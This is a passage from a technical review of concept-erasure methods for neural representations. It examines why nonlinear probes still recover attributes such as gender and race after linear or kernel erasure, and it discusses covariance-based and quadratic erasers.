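The recovery after linear erasure does not depend on the mapping network. Nonlinear probes also scored more than 90 percent in the RLACE experiment, which used the same words but no mapping network. In the kernel experiment, the linear eraser seems to have gone through the full pipeline, which would explain why a linear probe scored 54 percent on its output, a few points above the baseline.

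For the nonlinear erasers, the network could matter a lot. A linear probe was at chance in the approximate feature space, but same-kernel probes on the edited word vectors scored up to 93 percent. The steps around the projection must have preserved that signal or reintroduced it.

The Nyström approximation is one such step. For 300 coordinates, a quadratic kernel has 45,451 features and a cubic one has about 4.6 million. The eraser used only 1,024 features, while the probes used the exact kernel, so the eraser could not remove gender information outside those 1,024 features.

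The network also introduces error. After a projection in feature space, there may be no word vector whose features match the result, so even a perfectly trained network may only approximate it. Ravfogel and colleagues measured an average relative squared error of 1.81 percent, with a range of 0.45 to 7.94 percent. For the weakest polynomial kernel, (0.05·xᵀy + 1)², all products of two coordinates together make up only about 0.2 percent of a feature vector's squared length, so a network could leave every one of them unchanged and still have a low error. The network adds its output to its input, so anything it does not learn to change remains in the result.

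Differences between kernels can't fully explain the failed transfer either. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that another kernel, or the same kernel with other settings, has different features. But every cubic kernel (γxᵀy + α)³ with positive γ and α can express all polynomials up to degree three. Changing γ and α changes only how much weight each product gets. If the eraser had removed everything an unrestricted cubic probe could use to lower its loss, changing these settings would not have brought it back.

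### Weak kernels look like protection

The weights that kernels give to products of two coordinates explain much of the pattern in the same-kernel tests. On vectors of length 1, each kernel here depends only on c = xᵀy, and this weight is the coefficient of c². It is 3αγ² for the cubic kernel, γ² for the quadratic kernel (γc + α)², and 2γ²e^(−2γ) for the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). The next table compares these weights with the accuracies Ravfogel and colleagues report for probes that use the same kernel as the eraser.

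| Kernel and settings | Weight on pairwise products | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, γ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 49 |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.1 | 0.016 | 49 |
| Quadratic, γ = 0.15 | 0.023 | 54–56 |
| Cubic, γ = 0.1, α = 1 | 0.030 | 65 |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.15 | 0.033 | 68 |
| Cubic, γ = 0.1, α = 1.2 | 0.036 | 72 |
| Cubic, γ = 0.15, α = 0.8 | 0.054 | 88 |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.2 | 0.054 | 89 |
| Cubic, γ = 0.15, α = 1.2 | 0.081 | 93 |

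Accuracy rises with the weight a kernel gives to pairwise products and hardly depends on which kernel supplies that weight. In the transfer test, the cubic probe had a weight of 0.225 and scored 98 percent, while the Gaussian probe had a weight of 0.099 and scored 96 percent. One would expect this if pairwise products still carried gender information after kernel erasure and an SVM with a fixed penalty on its coefficients could use them only when the kernel gave them enough weight. It also suggests that second-order signal accounts for a good part of the recovery on GloVe, although a larger γ also raises the weight of higher-order products.

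On this reading, much of the apparent protection came from weak probes rather than the eraser. The uniform mixture results support this, because that probe scored 49 percent both on the output of its own eraser and after purely linear erasure, even though other probes scored 93 to 98 percent on the linearly erased vectors. The sigmoid probe behaved the same way. This comparison is missing for the remaining kernels, whose weak settings would need to be tested on vectors after linear erasure alone.

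### MLP probes on biographies and tweets

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, filled the gap on biographies and proposed an eraser of their own, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). It generalises INLP from linear classifiers to neural networks. IGBP trains an MLP to predict the concept label and takes its score f(x), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. It then moves each representation to

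x − f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. If f is linear, this is exactly INLP's projection. An MLP with ReLU units is linear within each region of space where the same units are active, so the step takes x to the boundary of the local linear classifier. If x ends up in another region, it may miss the MLP's true boundary. IGBP then trains a new MLP on the edited vectors and repeats.

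The step is a gradient step on the loss ½f(x)². Iskander and colleagues chose this loss because the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes for examples the probe already classifies confidently, and those are the most important examples to move. They stopped when a new probe came within 2 percent of the majority baseline, or when accuracy on the main task fell below 98 percent of its original value.

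The experiments compared IGBP with INLP, RLACE and the kernel eraser. The probe was a Gaussian SVM for GloVe embeddings and an MLP with two hidden layers of 512 units for biographies and tweets. BERT or the similar model RoBERTa represented the biographies, and DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, represented the tweets. The concept label for each tweet was whether its author wrote in African American or Standard American English, a stand-in for race. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs, with BERT and RoBERTa frozen.

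| Eraser | GloVe: gender | BERT: gender | RoBERTa: gender | Tweets: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 75.7 |
| INLP | 94.4 | 95.8 | 81.3 | 62.3 |
| RLACE | 92.5 | 98.6 | 90.9 | 61.9 |
| Kernel eraser | 96.2 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 73.6 |
| IGBP | 69.9 | 69.7 | 65.7 | 56.5 |

Iskander and colleagues call these accuracies "leakage", but they still include the baseline. Subtracting the 53.5 percent baseline from the RLACE experiments leaves about 46 points of leakage on BERT biographies before erasure, 45 after RLACE, 42 after INLP and 16 after IGBP. In the original RLACE experiments, the method reduced a linear probe's accuracy on frozen BERT to the baseline, but an MLP could still recover nearly all of the gender information.

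Some of the nonlinear probes' accuracy on the biographies could still come from a leftover difference in means. RLACE's inventors first reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions, while Iskander and colleagues kept all 768 and did not report a linear probe on the biographies, so it is unclear how much linear signal their version left. On GloVe, they reported linear accuracy of 53.8 percent after RLACE and 55.0 percent after INLP, so a leftover difference in means can hardly explain the nonlinear probes' scores above 90 percent.

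On the tweets, by contrast, if the two dialects are equally common, as in the INLP experiments whose set-up was reused, either linear eraser reduced leakage from 26 points to 12. It removed about half of what an MLP could use, perhaps because race was a weaker signal to begin with. The kernel eraser reduced leakage by only about two points.

Fine-tuning BERT for occupation prediction did not make the concept harder to recover. The MLP still scored 97.1 percent after INLP, 98.3 after RLACE and 98.7 after kernel erasure, compared with 65.5 after IGBP.

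IGBP was clearly the strongest of the four, and it lowered occupation accuracy on frozen BERT only slightly, from 79.9 to 78.8 percent. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their true occupation fell from 15.6 to 9.9 points, compared with about 13.5 for the linear erasers. But after IGBP, a probe still identified gender in 70 percent of biographies, well above chance. That figure partly reflects IGBP's stopping rule, which limits the damage to the main task. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a later eraser, LEOPARD, removed almost all gender information from GloVe vectors when it kept few enough dimensions.

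In these experiments, sentiment is only the task to preserve. Ravfogel and colleagues and Iskander and colleagues both predicted the sentiment of tweets while erasing race, so their results do not show how well a nonlinear probe would recover sentiment after linear erasure.

### Faces and chest X-rays in 2026

The studies so far used word vectors from 2014 and small language models from 2018 and 2019, and none tested LEACE with a nonlinear probe. In November 2026, He and colleagues did so on images. In their scenario, a hospital shares image representations for one authorised task and wants to hide another property. An attacker knows that property for some of the images and tries to infer it for the rest.

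Their first dataset contains 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The authorised task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the property to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are closely linked, since 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a pneumothorax. The second dataset is CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They formed 85 pairs from these attributes, each with one attribute as the task and one to hide, and tested four general-purpose image models. All the representations have 768 coordinates.

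They split the data by patient or by person into five parts and tested on each part in turn. They used 80 percent of the people in the other four parts to fit the LEACE eraser and the remaining 20 percent to train the attackers, so the attackers never trained on data used to fit the eraser. The attackers were a logistic regression and an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, whose results they averaged over three random starts.

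They report AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, so their figures are not comparable with the accuracies above. If the attacker's scores are normally distributed within each class with equal variance, and the classes are equally common, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of about 82 percent, and 0.77 to about 70 percent.

On CelebA, a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new people, the linear probe scored between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, while the MLP probe scored between 0.863 and 0.903. An organisation that checked its release only with a linear probe would have missed nearly all of the information the MLP recovered.

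However, a high score can come from the diagnosis alone. Predicting whether a patient has a tube only from whether they have a pneumothorax gives an AUROC of 0.886. He and colleagues therefore also measured a conditional AUROC, which compares only images with the same task label and gives the attacker that label. A conditional AUROC above 0.5 means that the representation contains information about the tube beyond the diagnosis.

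After LEACE, the conditional AUROC on CelebA was 0.860 to 0.900, so 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original signal within task groups survived, measured as the distance above 0.5. On the X-rays, with a model trained on chest images, it fell from 0.870 to 0.771, so about 73 percent survived. Logistic regression fell much further, from 0.822 to 0.606. Without the diagnosis, the strongest attacker on the X-rays scored 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone. A hospital that compared only those two scores would wrongly conclude that its release revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis.

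The surviving signal has several sources, including sampling error in the means and the linear signal that LEACE can leave within each task group, as with the surgeons and nurses whose gender effects cancel overall. To separate these two from the rest, He and colleagues refitted the erasers on the released images themselves and tried a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means within each task group instead of overall. With both changes, the linear attacker was at chance in both groups (0.502 and 0.483), compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for ordinary LEACE. The MLP attacker's score fell from 0.740 to 0.655, still above chance. Differences in group means therefore explained part of the MLP's success on the X-rays, but a substantial part had other sources.

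They also tested an eraser that other researchers had proposed for medical images. It predicts each representation from the hidden property and subtracts the prediction, so, like EleutherAI's oracle variant, it shifts each image's representation according to that image's label. The MLP attacker's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 without erasure to 0.944 after it, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another image model.

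### How probe training changes the figure

Recovery accuracy depends on the probe and how it was trained, as well as on the representation. The clearest example is GloVe after INLP, where Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a Gaussian SVM performed at chance, while Iskander and colleagues (2023) found that one reached 94.4 percent. The two studies fit INLP slightly differently, since only the 2020 version included neutral words, but a different kernel width could produce a gap this large by itself. In the kernel erasure experiment, accuracy rose from 49 to 89 percent when γ increased from 0.1 to 0.2.

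An MLP's width limits how many directions it can combine. Suppose the classes differ slightly in variance in each of a hundred coordinates. If computing each coordinate's absolute value takes two units, 128 units can cover only 64 coordinates. Width matters less when a few directions carry the signal. Iskander and colleagues widened and deepened the MLP inside IGBP and reduced the occupation gap only slightly further, but they varied the network used for erasure, not the probe that tests its output.

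Training length matters more after linear erasure than before it. Ignoring its constant term, a hidden unit computes max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and

max(0, u) = (u + |u|)/2.

At the start of training, when the network gives every example nearly the same prediction, the gradient on the unit's output weight is proportional to the difference between the classes' average activations. Because the class means are equal, the average of u is the same in both classes, and the average activations differ by only half the difference in the average of |u|. If the classes differ in spread along just a few of 768 directions, a unit with random weights hardly responds to that difference. Gradient descent first has to turn the unit's weights towards those directions. Validation accuracy may stay near chance while this happens, so a run that stops early can end before accuracy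 improves.

For the same reason, runs from different random starts can reach different solutions. Averaging their results is sensible for comparing erasers, but the best run, chosen on validation data and then tested on new data, is more relevant to whether an attacker could succeed. Iskander and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five runs for race in tweets after IGBP, with an average only 6.5 points above 50%. Those runs repeated the eraser as well as the probe, so the spread isn't due to the probe alone.

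The number of labelled examples affects how much of the signal a probe can find. Iskander and colleagues measured this with minimum description length. They trained the probe on the first 2 percent of the data, counted the bits needed to encode the next batch of labels using the probe's predictions, added that batch to the training data, and repeated this until they had used all the data. For BERT representations of biographies, each gender label took about 0.03 bits before erasure, 0.08 after RLACE, 0.13 after INLP and 0.60 after IGBP. One bit per label would mean the probe didn't help. RLACE lowered final accuracy by less than one percentage point but more than doubled the bits needed to encode the labels. It therefore made gender harder to learn from limited data, even though it hardly changed what an MLP could learn from 255,000 biographies.

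Sample size may also explain part of the contrast between faces and X-rays. Based on the proportions He and colleagues give, their attackers trained on roughly 23,000 faces but only about 2,800 X-rays, of which about 200 showed a tube. Scarce data also made their choice of attacker less reliable, because they chose between logistic regression and the MLP by performance on validation images, of which only one to nine showed a tube without a pneumothorax. With two of the three image models, this procedure sometimes picked the weaker attacker. For those models, the reported conditional AUROCs were 0.671 and 0.648, while the MLP alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

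Only 7.4 percent of the X-rays show a tube, so a classifier that always answers "no tube" is right 92.6 percent of the time, and a probe with 93 percent accuracy would have found almost nothing. AUROC avoids this problem, but its scores still vary by chance. When He and colleagues shuffled the attackers' training labels within each diagnosis, 2.5 percent of the runs on the X-rays scored above about 0.58. On CelebA, the corresponding cutoff was 0.523.

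The choices made in setting up a probe can hide a signal, but they seldom create one on properly separated test data. A probe that succeeds well beyond chance on new examples shows that the label is recoverable, while a failure shows only that one probe, with one set of choices, did not recover it. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned BERT against adversaries, classifiers that try to predict gender while BERT learns to prevent it. The adversaries were close to chance by the end of training, but new classifiers recovered gender with more than 99 percent accuracy, whether the adversary had been linear or an MLP.

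A probe's success before erasure is not enough to make its failure afterward informative. The sigmoid and uniform-mixture probes scored above 99 percent on the original GloVe vectors, but the signal there was linear, so the check did not establish that they could detect a covariance difference. A better check would add covariance differences of known sizes to data without one and find the smallest that the probe detects with the same settings and number of examples.

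## Covariance differences or higher moments

After LEACE, an MLP probe may recover a concept from differences in the class covariances, from higher moments, or from both. The choice of eraser depends on which, because making the covariances equal would remove the signal they carry but leave any signal in higher moments. Researchers can investigate this by comparing a quadratic probe with an MLP, training probes on artificial data that reproduces only the means and covariances, or erasing the signal in stages.

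### Comparing a quadratic probe with an MLP

When the class means are exactly equal, a quadratic probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant prediction only if the class covariances differ. So if an MLP beats the constant prediction and a well-fitted quadratic probe does not, the signal lies in higher moments. Accuracy is less reliable for this comparison, because a quadratic rule can classify most points correctly even when the class covariances are equal, as in the example with a hidden product of three coordinates.

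If the quadratic probe does as well as the MLP, the covariances must differ, but that difference may not explain all of the quadratic probe's accuracy. In the example of surgeons and nurses whose gender effects cancel, about 15 points of that accuracy come from the tight clustering of the data, which covariances do not measure.

A quadratic probe that does worse than the MLP is harder to interpret. Higher moments could explain the gap, but the probe could also be difficult to fit. A few extreme values can dominate the squares, and the largest language models in the experiments below have 5,376 coordinates, which give about 14.5 million products.

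Researchers do not seem to have published this comparison for representations erased with LEACE. Simai and colleagues tested their own eraser with MLPs, Gaussian SVMs and a nearest-neighbour classifier, but not with a quadratic probe. The closest evidence comes from Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell land birds from water birds on photographs in which the background always matched the bird. During training, they used LEACE to erase the background at the ninth layer. On new images, a refitted linear probe identified the background with an AUROC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The linear score may exceed 0.5 partly because LEACE equalises the means only on its fitting data, as He and colleagues point out.

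Fel and colleagues attribute the nonlinear probe's success to the covariances. They plotted the two classes along the two directions of greatest variance and found clouds with the same centre but different orientations. A nonlinear probe restricted to those two directions reached an AUROC of 0.842. These results establish that the covariances differ, and Fel and colleagues conclude that a quadratic probe could recover the background. However, their reported scores come from a general nonlinear probe, which could also use higher moments.

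### Gaussian surrogates

An experimenter can also train the same kind of probe on artificial data whose classes differ only in covariance. These *surrogates* are Gaussian samples drawn with each class's mean and covariance after erasure. A Gaussian's mean and covariance determine all its higher moments, so the surrogates contain no independent higher-order signal. If the probe does as well on new surrogates as on new real representations, the covariance difference is large enough to account for the recovery. If it does no better than chance on the surrogates but succeeds on real data, the signal lies in higher moments.

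In a related 2024 test described by Quirke and Belrose, Belrose and colleagues trained image classifiers on real images. At various points in training, they tested the classifiers on synthetic images that matched only the low-order statistics of the real ones. The classifiers did well on the synthetic images early in training but not later, which suggests that networks learn to use means and covariances before higher moments. If MLP probes learn in the same order, a briefly trained probe will mostly detect covariance differences and understate the contribution of higher moments.

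### A Gaussian estimate of the remaining information

The covariances also give an estimate of how much information about the label remains. The information that a representation X carries about a binary label Z is

I(X; Z) = h(X) − p·h(X | Z = 1) − (1 − p)·h(X | Z = 0),

where p is the share of class 1 and h is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits, and a label that divides the examples evenly contains one bit. The entropies of real representations are hard to measure, but a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions with covariance Σ has an entropy of ½ log((2πe)^d det Σ). Putting this formula in place of each entropy gives the estimate

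½[log det Σ − p·log det Σ₁ − (1 − p)·log det Σ₀].

Here Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the class covariances and Σ is the pooled covariance, which equals pΣ₁ + (1 − p)Σ₀ when the means are equal. If these matrices are invertible, the estimate is zero when the class covariances are equal and positive otherwise. It does not change under an invertible linear map, so it is the same for LEACE and Mean Projection once the experimenter drops the removed dimension.

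For Gaussian classes, the estimate is an upper bound on the true information. The class entropies are exact, but the pooled data is a mixture of two Gaussians, which is not itself Gaussian if the covariances differ. A Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so the first term, the entropy of the pooled data, is too large. The Gaussian has the greatest entropy because the logarithm of its density is quadratic in x, so the average of that logarithm depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, as *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) notes. If g is the Gaussian density with the same mean and covariance as the data, the average of −log g(x) over the data equals the entropy of g, and this average is never smaller than the entropy of the data.

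For other distributions, the estimate also overstates the class entropies, which it subtracts, so it can be too high or too low. The table below compares the estimate with the true information in five examples where the classes have equal means and are equally common.

| Example | Best accuracy on real data (%) | Best accuracy on Gaussian surrogates (%) | Gaussian estimate (bits) | True information (bits) |
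|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal coordinate, variances 1 and 4 | 66 | 66 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| One coordinate, variances 1 and 4, with the excess due to 3% of women | 51 | 66 | 0.16 | under 0.02 |
| Two normal coordinates, correlations +0.8 and −0.8 | 80 | 80 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Four clusters with the same correlations | 96 | 80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Hidden product of three coordinates | 100 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

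In the second example, men and 97 percent of women have a variance of 1, but the other 3 percent of women have a variance of 101, which raises the women's overall variance to 4. A surrogate spreads this extra variance over all women, which makes them much easier to identify than they really are. In the last example, a signal identifies every real point, but the surrogates don't contain it. The covariances alone therefore don't give a lower or upper bound on what a probe can recover.

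Even for Gaussian classes, the bound becomes loose when many coordinates differ in variance between the classes. Ten independent coordinates, each with variance 1 in one class and 4 in the other, give a bound of 1.61 bits, although the label contains only one bit.

Sampling error is a more serious obstacle in practice. Two classes with identical true covariances will have slightly different sample covariances, and the estimate adds up these chance differences over all directions. For Gaussian classes of equal size, with d coordinates and n examples, where n is much larger than d, the average estimate is d(d + 1)/(4n) nats, even though the true value is zero. With the 767 dimensions that LEACE leaves in BERT and the 255,710 training biographies from INLP's experiments, that average is 0.83 bits, close to the 1 bit that a label carries when two classes are equal in size. An experimenter can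 repeat the calculation with shuffled labels and subtract the result.

Surrogates have the same problem, because a probe can learn to tell Gaussian samples apart from chance differences in the covariances used to draw them. The experimenter can measure this effect with surrogates drawn from shuffled classes, or avoid it by training the probe on surrogates and testing it on new real representations, where those chance differences do not help.

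### Removing two covariance directions from 13 language models

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased the signal in stages. They used 13 models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and took representations from the middle layer of each. They erased three concepts: gender in the *Bias in Bios* biographies, a safety label on pairs of chatbot responses, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in a set of evaluation questions. Each of the 39 combinations of model and concept had 7,200 training, 2,400 validation and 2,400 test examples.

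They first applied LEACE. They then computed the covariance difference and found the two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. These are perpendicular directions along which the variances of the two classes differ strongly. Projecting both out removed two more dimensions from every representation. Finally, they applied an iterative eraser that uses the gradients of an MLP.

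After each stage, a new MLP probe with 128 hidden units was trained to predict the concept. Training ran for 200 gradient steps or until validation performance stopped improving, whichever came first. The table gives mean accuracy over the 13 models, in percent.

| Concept | Majority baseline | After LEACE | After also removing two covariance directions | After the gradient-based stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
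| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

Removing the two directions cut the leakage from 13.3 to 0.3 points for sycophancy, from 20.4 to 14.8 for gender and from 22.2 to 11.5 for safety. This suggests that the sycophancy signal left by LEACE was almost entirely a covariance difference, while the gender and safety signals also depended on higher moments.

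The models behind the averages differ widely, as these six show. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy after LEACE and then after removing the two covariance directions.

| Model | Sycophancy (%) | Gender (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.0 → 55.0 | 82.2 → 78.8 | 75.9 → 51.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.1 → 56.9 | 63.8 → 56.2 | 62.3 → 51.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.1 → 55.1 | 70.4 → 58.0 | 73.5 → 60.9 |
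| Gemma-3-12B | 61.3 → 55.6 | 53.9 → 60.6 | 58.9 → 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.6 → 55.1 | 88.9 → 79.4 | 83.7 → 82.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 92.0 → 55.1 | 85.1 → 81.5 | 82.5 → 81.1 |

For sycophancy in Mistral-7B, two directions accounted for the whole gap between 92 percent accuracy and the baseline. For safety, two directions accounted for almost none of the gap in the same model but all of it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average fall in accuracy for safety therefore combines models in which two directions seem to hold the whole signal with models in which they hold almost none.

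Avitan and colleagues also erased 40 attributes from the image model CLIP's representations of CelebA photographs. Removing the two directions lowered the average leakage only from 6.4 to 5.1 points. For the attribute "Male", leakage was 37.3 points after LEACE and 37.7 after the second stage. However, they had only 1,200 training images for 768 coordinates, so at least one class had 600 images or fewer, and chance may have largely determined which eigenvectors came first.

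A leftover difference in means is unlikely to explain the results on language models, because the probes were trained on the same examples that Avitan and colleagues used to fit LEACE, and the class means of those examples are exactly equal after erasure. The true means could still differ. With 7,200 examples and 896 to 5,376 coordinates, sampling error could leave a difference of roughly 0.7 to 1.7 standard deviations if the classes were Gaussian with equal covariances.

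### Probes that stop at the baseline

After the second stage, 16 of the 39 probes scored within half a point of the baseline, 12 of them for sycophancy and four for safety. Most of these scores match the baseline to a tenth of a point. With 2,400 test examples, a probe that had learned only noise would usually miss the baseline by more than that. These matches suggest that the probe gave every example the same answer. A probe does this when there is nothing to learn, but also when training ends before the probe finds a signal. When the means are equal, an MLP starts with little gradient, so 200 steps may not be enough.

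The Gemma-3-12B result for gender shows that this can happen. The probe scored 53.9 percent after LEACE, the same as the baseline, but 60.6 percent after Avitan and colleagues had removed two more directions. The second stage applies the same function to every example, so it cannot add information about gender. Chance is unlikely to explain the increase, since sampling error on 2,400 examples is about one point. The signal must already have been present after LEACE, but the first probe missed it.

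Further erasure can therefore make a remaining signal easier to learn. Quirke and Belrose saw something similar when they trained new networks on image datasets after removing mean and covariance differences. On some datasets, convolutional networks learned faster after approximate quadratic erasure than after LEACE alone, apparently because the edits worked like data augmentation, the practice of varying training images to improve learning.

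Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report an even larger discrepancy. After they applied an early version of their eraser, MLP probes performed at chance, while an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80 percent accuracy on the same representations. They concluded that the MLPs had failed mainly because they were hard to train.

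The sycophancy result could contain the same error. The probe had learned the concept well with the two directions present, so the sharp falls in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B after their removal clearly show that those directions mattered to it. But the falls don't show that nothing about the concept remained. A Gaussian SVM or a much longer training run on the same representations would test that better.

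### Deleting a direction also deletes its higher moments

Even with perfect probes, the second stage would not cleanly separate covariance signal from higher moments. Projecting out a direction removes the variance along it, but also the skewness and other higher moments along it, and the products of that coordinate with the remaining ones. A fall in accuracy can come from losing any of these.

Suppose the earlier representation, with coordinates a, b and z·a·b, has a little noise, and that a has a slightly larger variance in one class. The covariance difference then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along a. The variance difference alone would barely help a probe, but the product of the three coordinates identifies the class almost perfectly. Once the eraser deletes a, the other two coordinates contain no information about z, and the best accuracy falls to 50 percent.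 Almost all of this fall comes from losing the three-way product, so an experimenter would be wrong to attribute it to the covariances.

The opposite error occurs when the covariance difference extends over many directions. In the earlier example, where the women's variance is 1.2 times the men's in each of a hundred coordinates, deleting two coordinates lowers the best accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An experimenter who saw so small a drop might conclude that the signal lay in higher moments, although the classes differ only in variance.

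Biographies may be particularly prone to this second error. In the example of surgeons and nurses, the cancelling gender effects produce a covariance difference with two nonzero eigenvalues, so removing two directions would eliminate it. *Bias in Bios* has 28 occupations. If the gender effect points in a different direction in each, the covariance difference can have up to 54 nonzero eigenvalues, even when gender and occupation are independent. This could help explain why gender survived the second stage better than sycophancy or safety, but Avitan and colleagues did not report the eigenvalues needed to test this.

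These results therefore don't cleanly separate covariance signal from signal in higher moments. Some of the 5.6 points that gender lost may have come from higher moments, and some of the 14.8 points that remained may come from the covariances.

### Whether further eigenvectors are noise

Avitan and colleagues justify removing only two directions by arguing that, for a binary concept, the first two eigenvectors capture the difference in variance and later ones describe noise. They add that removing three or more did not reduce leakage further and began to lower accuracy on other tasks. The table they cite as evidence compares erasers but does not vary the number of eigenvectors.

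There is no mathematical reason to stop at two directions. With a binary label, the difference in means gives only one direction, but the covariance difference is a symmetric matrix that can have as many nonzero eigenvalues as the representation has dimensions. Quirke and Belrose remove leading covariance directions one at a time from data with several classes, recomputing the covariances after each removal, and note that this leaves some quadratic information behind.

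The argument from noise is more plausible if it is about estimation. Avitan and colleagues had about 3,600 examples per class for up to 5,376 coordinates, which would make many of the smaller eigenvalue estimates unreliable. But a direction can still carry signal when its eigenvalue can't be estimated reliably, and many such directions together can carry a lot.

Ranking the eigenvectors by raw eigenvalue also favours coordinates with high variance. If one coordinate has variances of 100 and 105 in the two classes and another has variances of 1 and 4, the first ranks higher because its difference is larger. By the Gaussian estimate, however, the first carries only about 0.0002 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.16 for the second.

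Rescaling the coordinates would change this order without changing the information in the data. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) makes the general point that an invertible map preserves information but changes the angles between directions. A ranking that avoids the problem uses the ratio r of the two class variances instead of their difference. If both class covariances have inverses, there is a choice of coordinates in which both are diagonal, and for equally common classes each coordinate then contributes

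½ log[(1 + r)/(2√r)]

to the Gaussian estimate. A ratio of 4 gives 0.16 bits, whatever the scale.

The claim could be tested directly by removing 2, 4, 8, 16 and more directions in this order, choosing them on the training data and fitting a new probe each time. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of any fall in accuracy came from losing dimensions alone. If leakage for gender kept falling much faster with the chosen directions than with random ones, the later eigenvectors would not be mere noise. If it stayed near 15 points, higher moments would be the more likely source. Equalising the covariances completely would avoid having to choose a cutoff.

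### The gradient-based third stage

The last stage of the experiment aims to remove whatever an MLP can still find. In each round, the eraser computes the gradient of an MLP's prediction at each representation. It keeps only the part of that gradient along directions in which the nearest unedited representations vary, so that the edited vector still resembles natural ones. It then subtracts a multiple of the representation's component along the resulting direction, about 29 times on average, but moves the representation by no more than a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. This continues for 60 rounds, with a newly trained MLP every eight.

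Avitan and colleagues compared erasers that did similar damage to other information. For each eraser, they considered only rounds that lowered accuracy on a second label by no more than a set number of points. The second label was the person's profession for gender, the more helpful response for safety and the preferred answer for sycophancy. With a limit of three points, the three-stage eraser's average leakage was 0.0 points in the 37 of 39 combinations where it met the limit. Average leakage was 18.6 points for LEACE alone and 8.9 points for LEACE with the two covariance directions.

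The two covariance directions contributed little to this final result. When Avitan and colleagues ran the gradient-based stage directly after LEACE, average leakage under the same limit was 1.0 point. We can't tell from the gradient-based stage which moments carried the signal, because an MLP's gradient responds to both covariance differences and higher moments.

They also compared the full three-stage eraser with Obliviator, an eraser by Akbari and colleagues that reduces the statistical dependence between representation and label. With a limit of three points, Obliviator's average leakage was 4.0 points. The difference was greatest for gender. With a limit of five points, the three-stage eraser reached the baseline on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator reached it on none.

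The size of this advantage is uncertain because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. In one, Obliviator met the limits in 13 to 19 of the 39 combinations and had zero leakage in those. In the other, it met them in all 39, with average leakage between 2.7 and 4.3 points.

The way Avitan and colleagues chose which round to report also favours iterative erasers. They measured leakage on the test set after each round and reported the acceptable round whose score was closest to the baseline, so a single round in which the probe failed to train could produce a reported leakage of zero. The probe used to evaluate the final result was also smaller than the MLPs inside the eraser, which had 512 hidden units, and it trained for a quarter of their 800 steps. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures depend on this probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

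## Erasers that also equalise the class covariances

Projecting out two covariance directions, as *MANCE* does after LEACE, can leave covariance differences in all the remaining directions. Quirke and Belrose derived quadratic LEACE (QLEACE), which removes the whole covariance difference. This could matter even if linear probes are the only concern, because a network can turn a covariance difference back into a difference in means. In the DINOv2 experiment by Fel and colleagues, for example, linear probes could recover the erased background within two layers.

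### Choosing the target and the maps

QLEACE has to give every class the same mean m and covariance S, but the polynomial theorems don't determine m or S. Quirke and Belrose choose the values that minimise the mean squared change to the representations.

The derivation first fixes m and S and looks for the cheapest way to give them to one class, with mean mᵢ and covariance Σᵢ. A result from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, supplies the answer:

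Tᵢ(x) = Aᵢ(x − mᵢ) + m, with Aᵢ = Σᵢ^(−½) (Σᵢ^½ S Σᵢ^½)^½ Σᵢ^(−½).

This map changes the class's covariance to S, because AᵢΣᵢAᵢ = S. Many other matrices would do the same, but most of them also rotate the points. Aᵢ is symmetric, so it only stretches and compresses the cloud along perpendicular directions. No other map to the same mean and covariance moves the points by a smaller mean squared distance, whatever the class's distribution.

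The second step chooses m and S. If λᵢ is the share of class i, the best choice minimises the sum of the classes' costs weighted by λᵢ. Quirke and Belrose prove that the solution is the mean and covariance of the *barycentre* of the class Gaussians, the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared transport distance to them. Its mean is the overall mean, Σ λᵢmᵢ, and its covariance is the only positive definite matrix that satisfies

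S = Σ λᵢ (S^½ Σᵢ S^½)^½.

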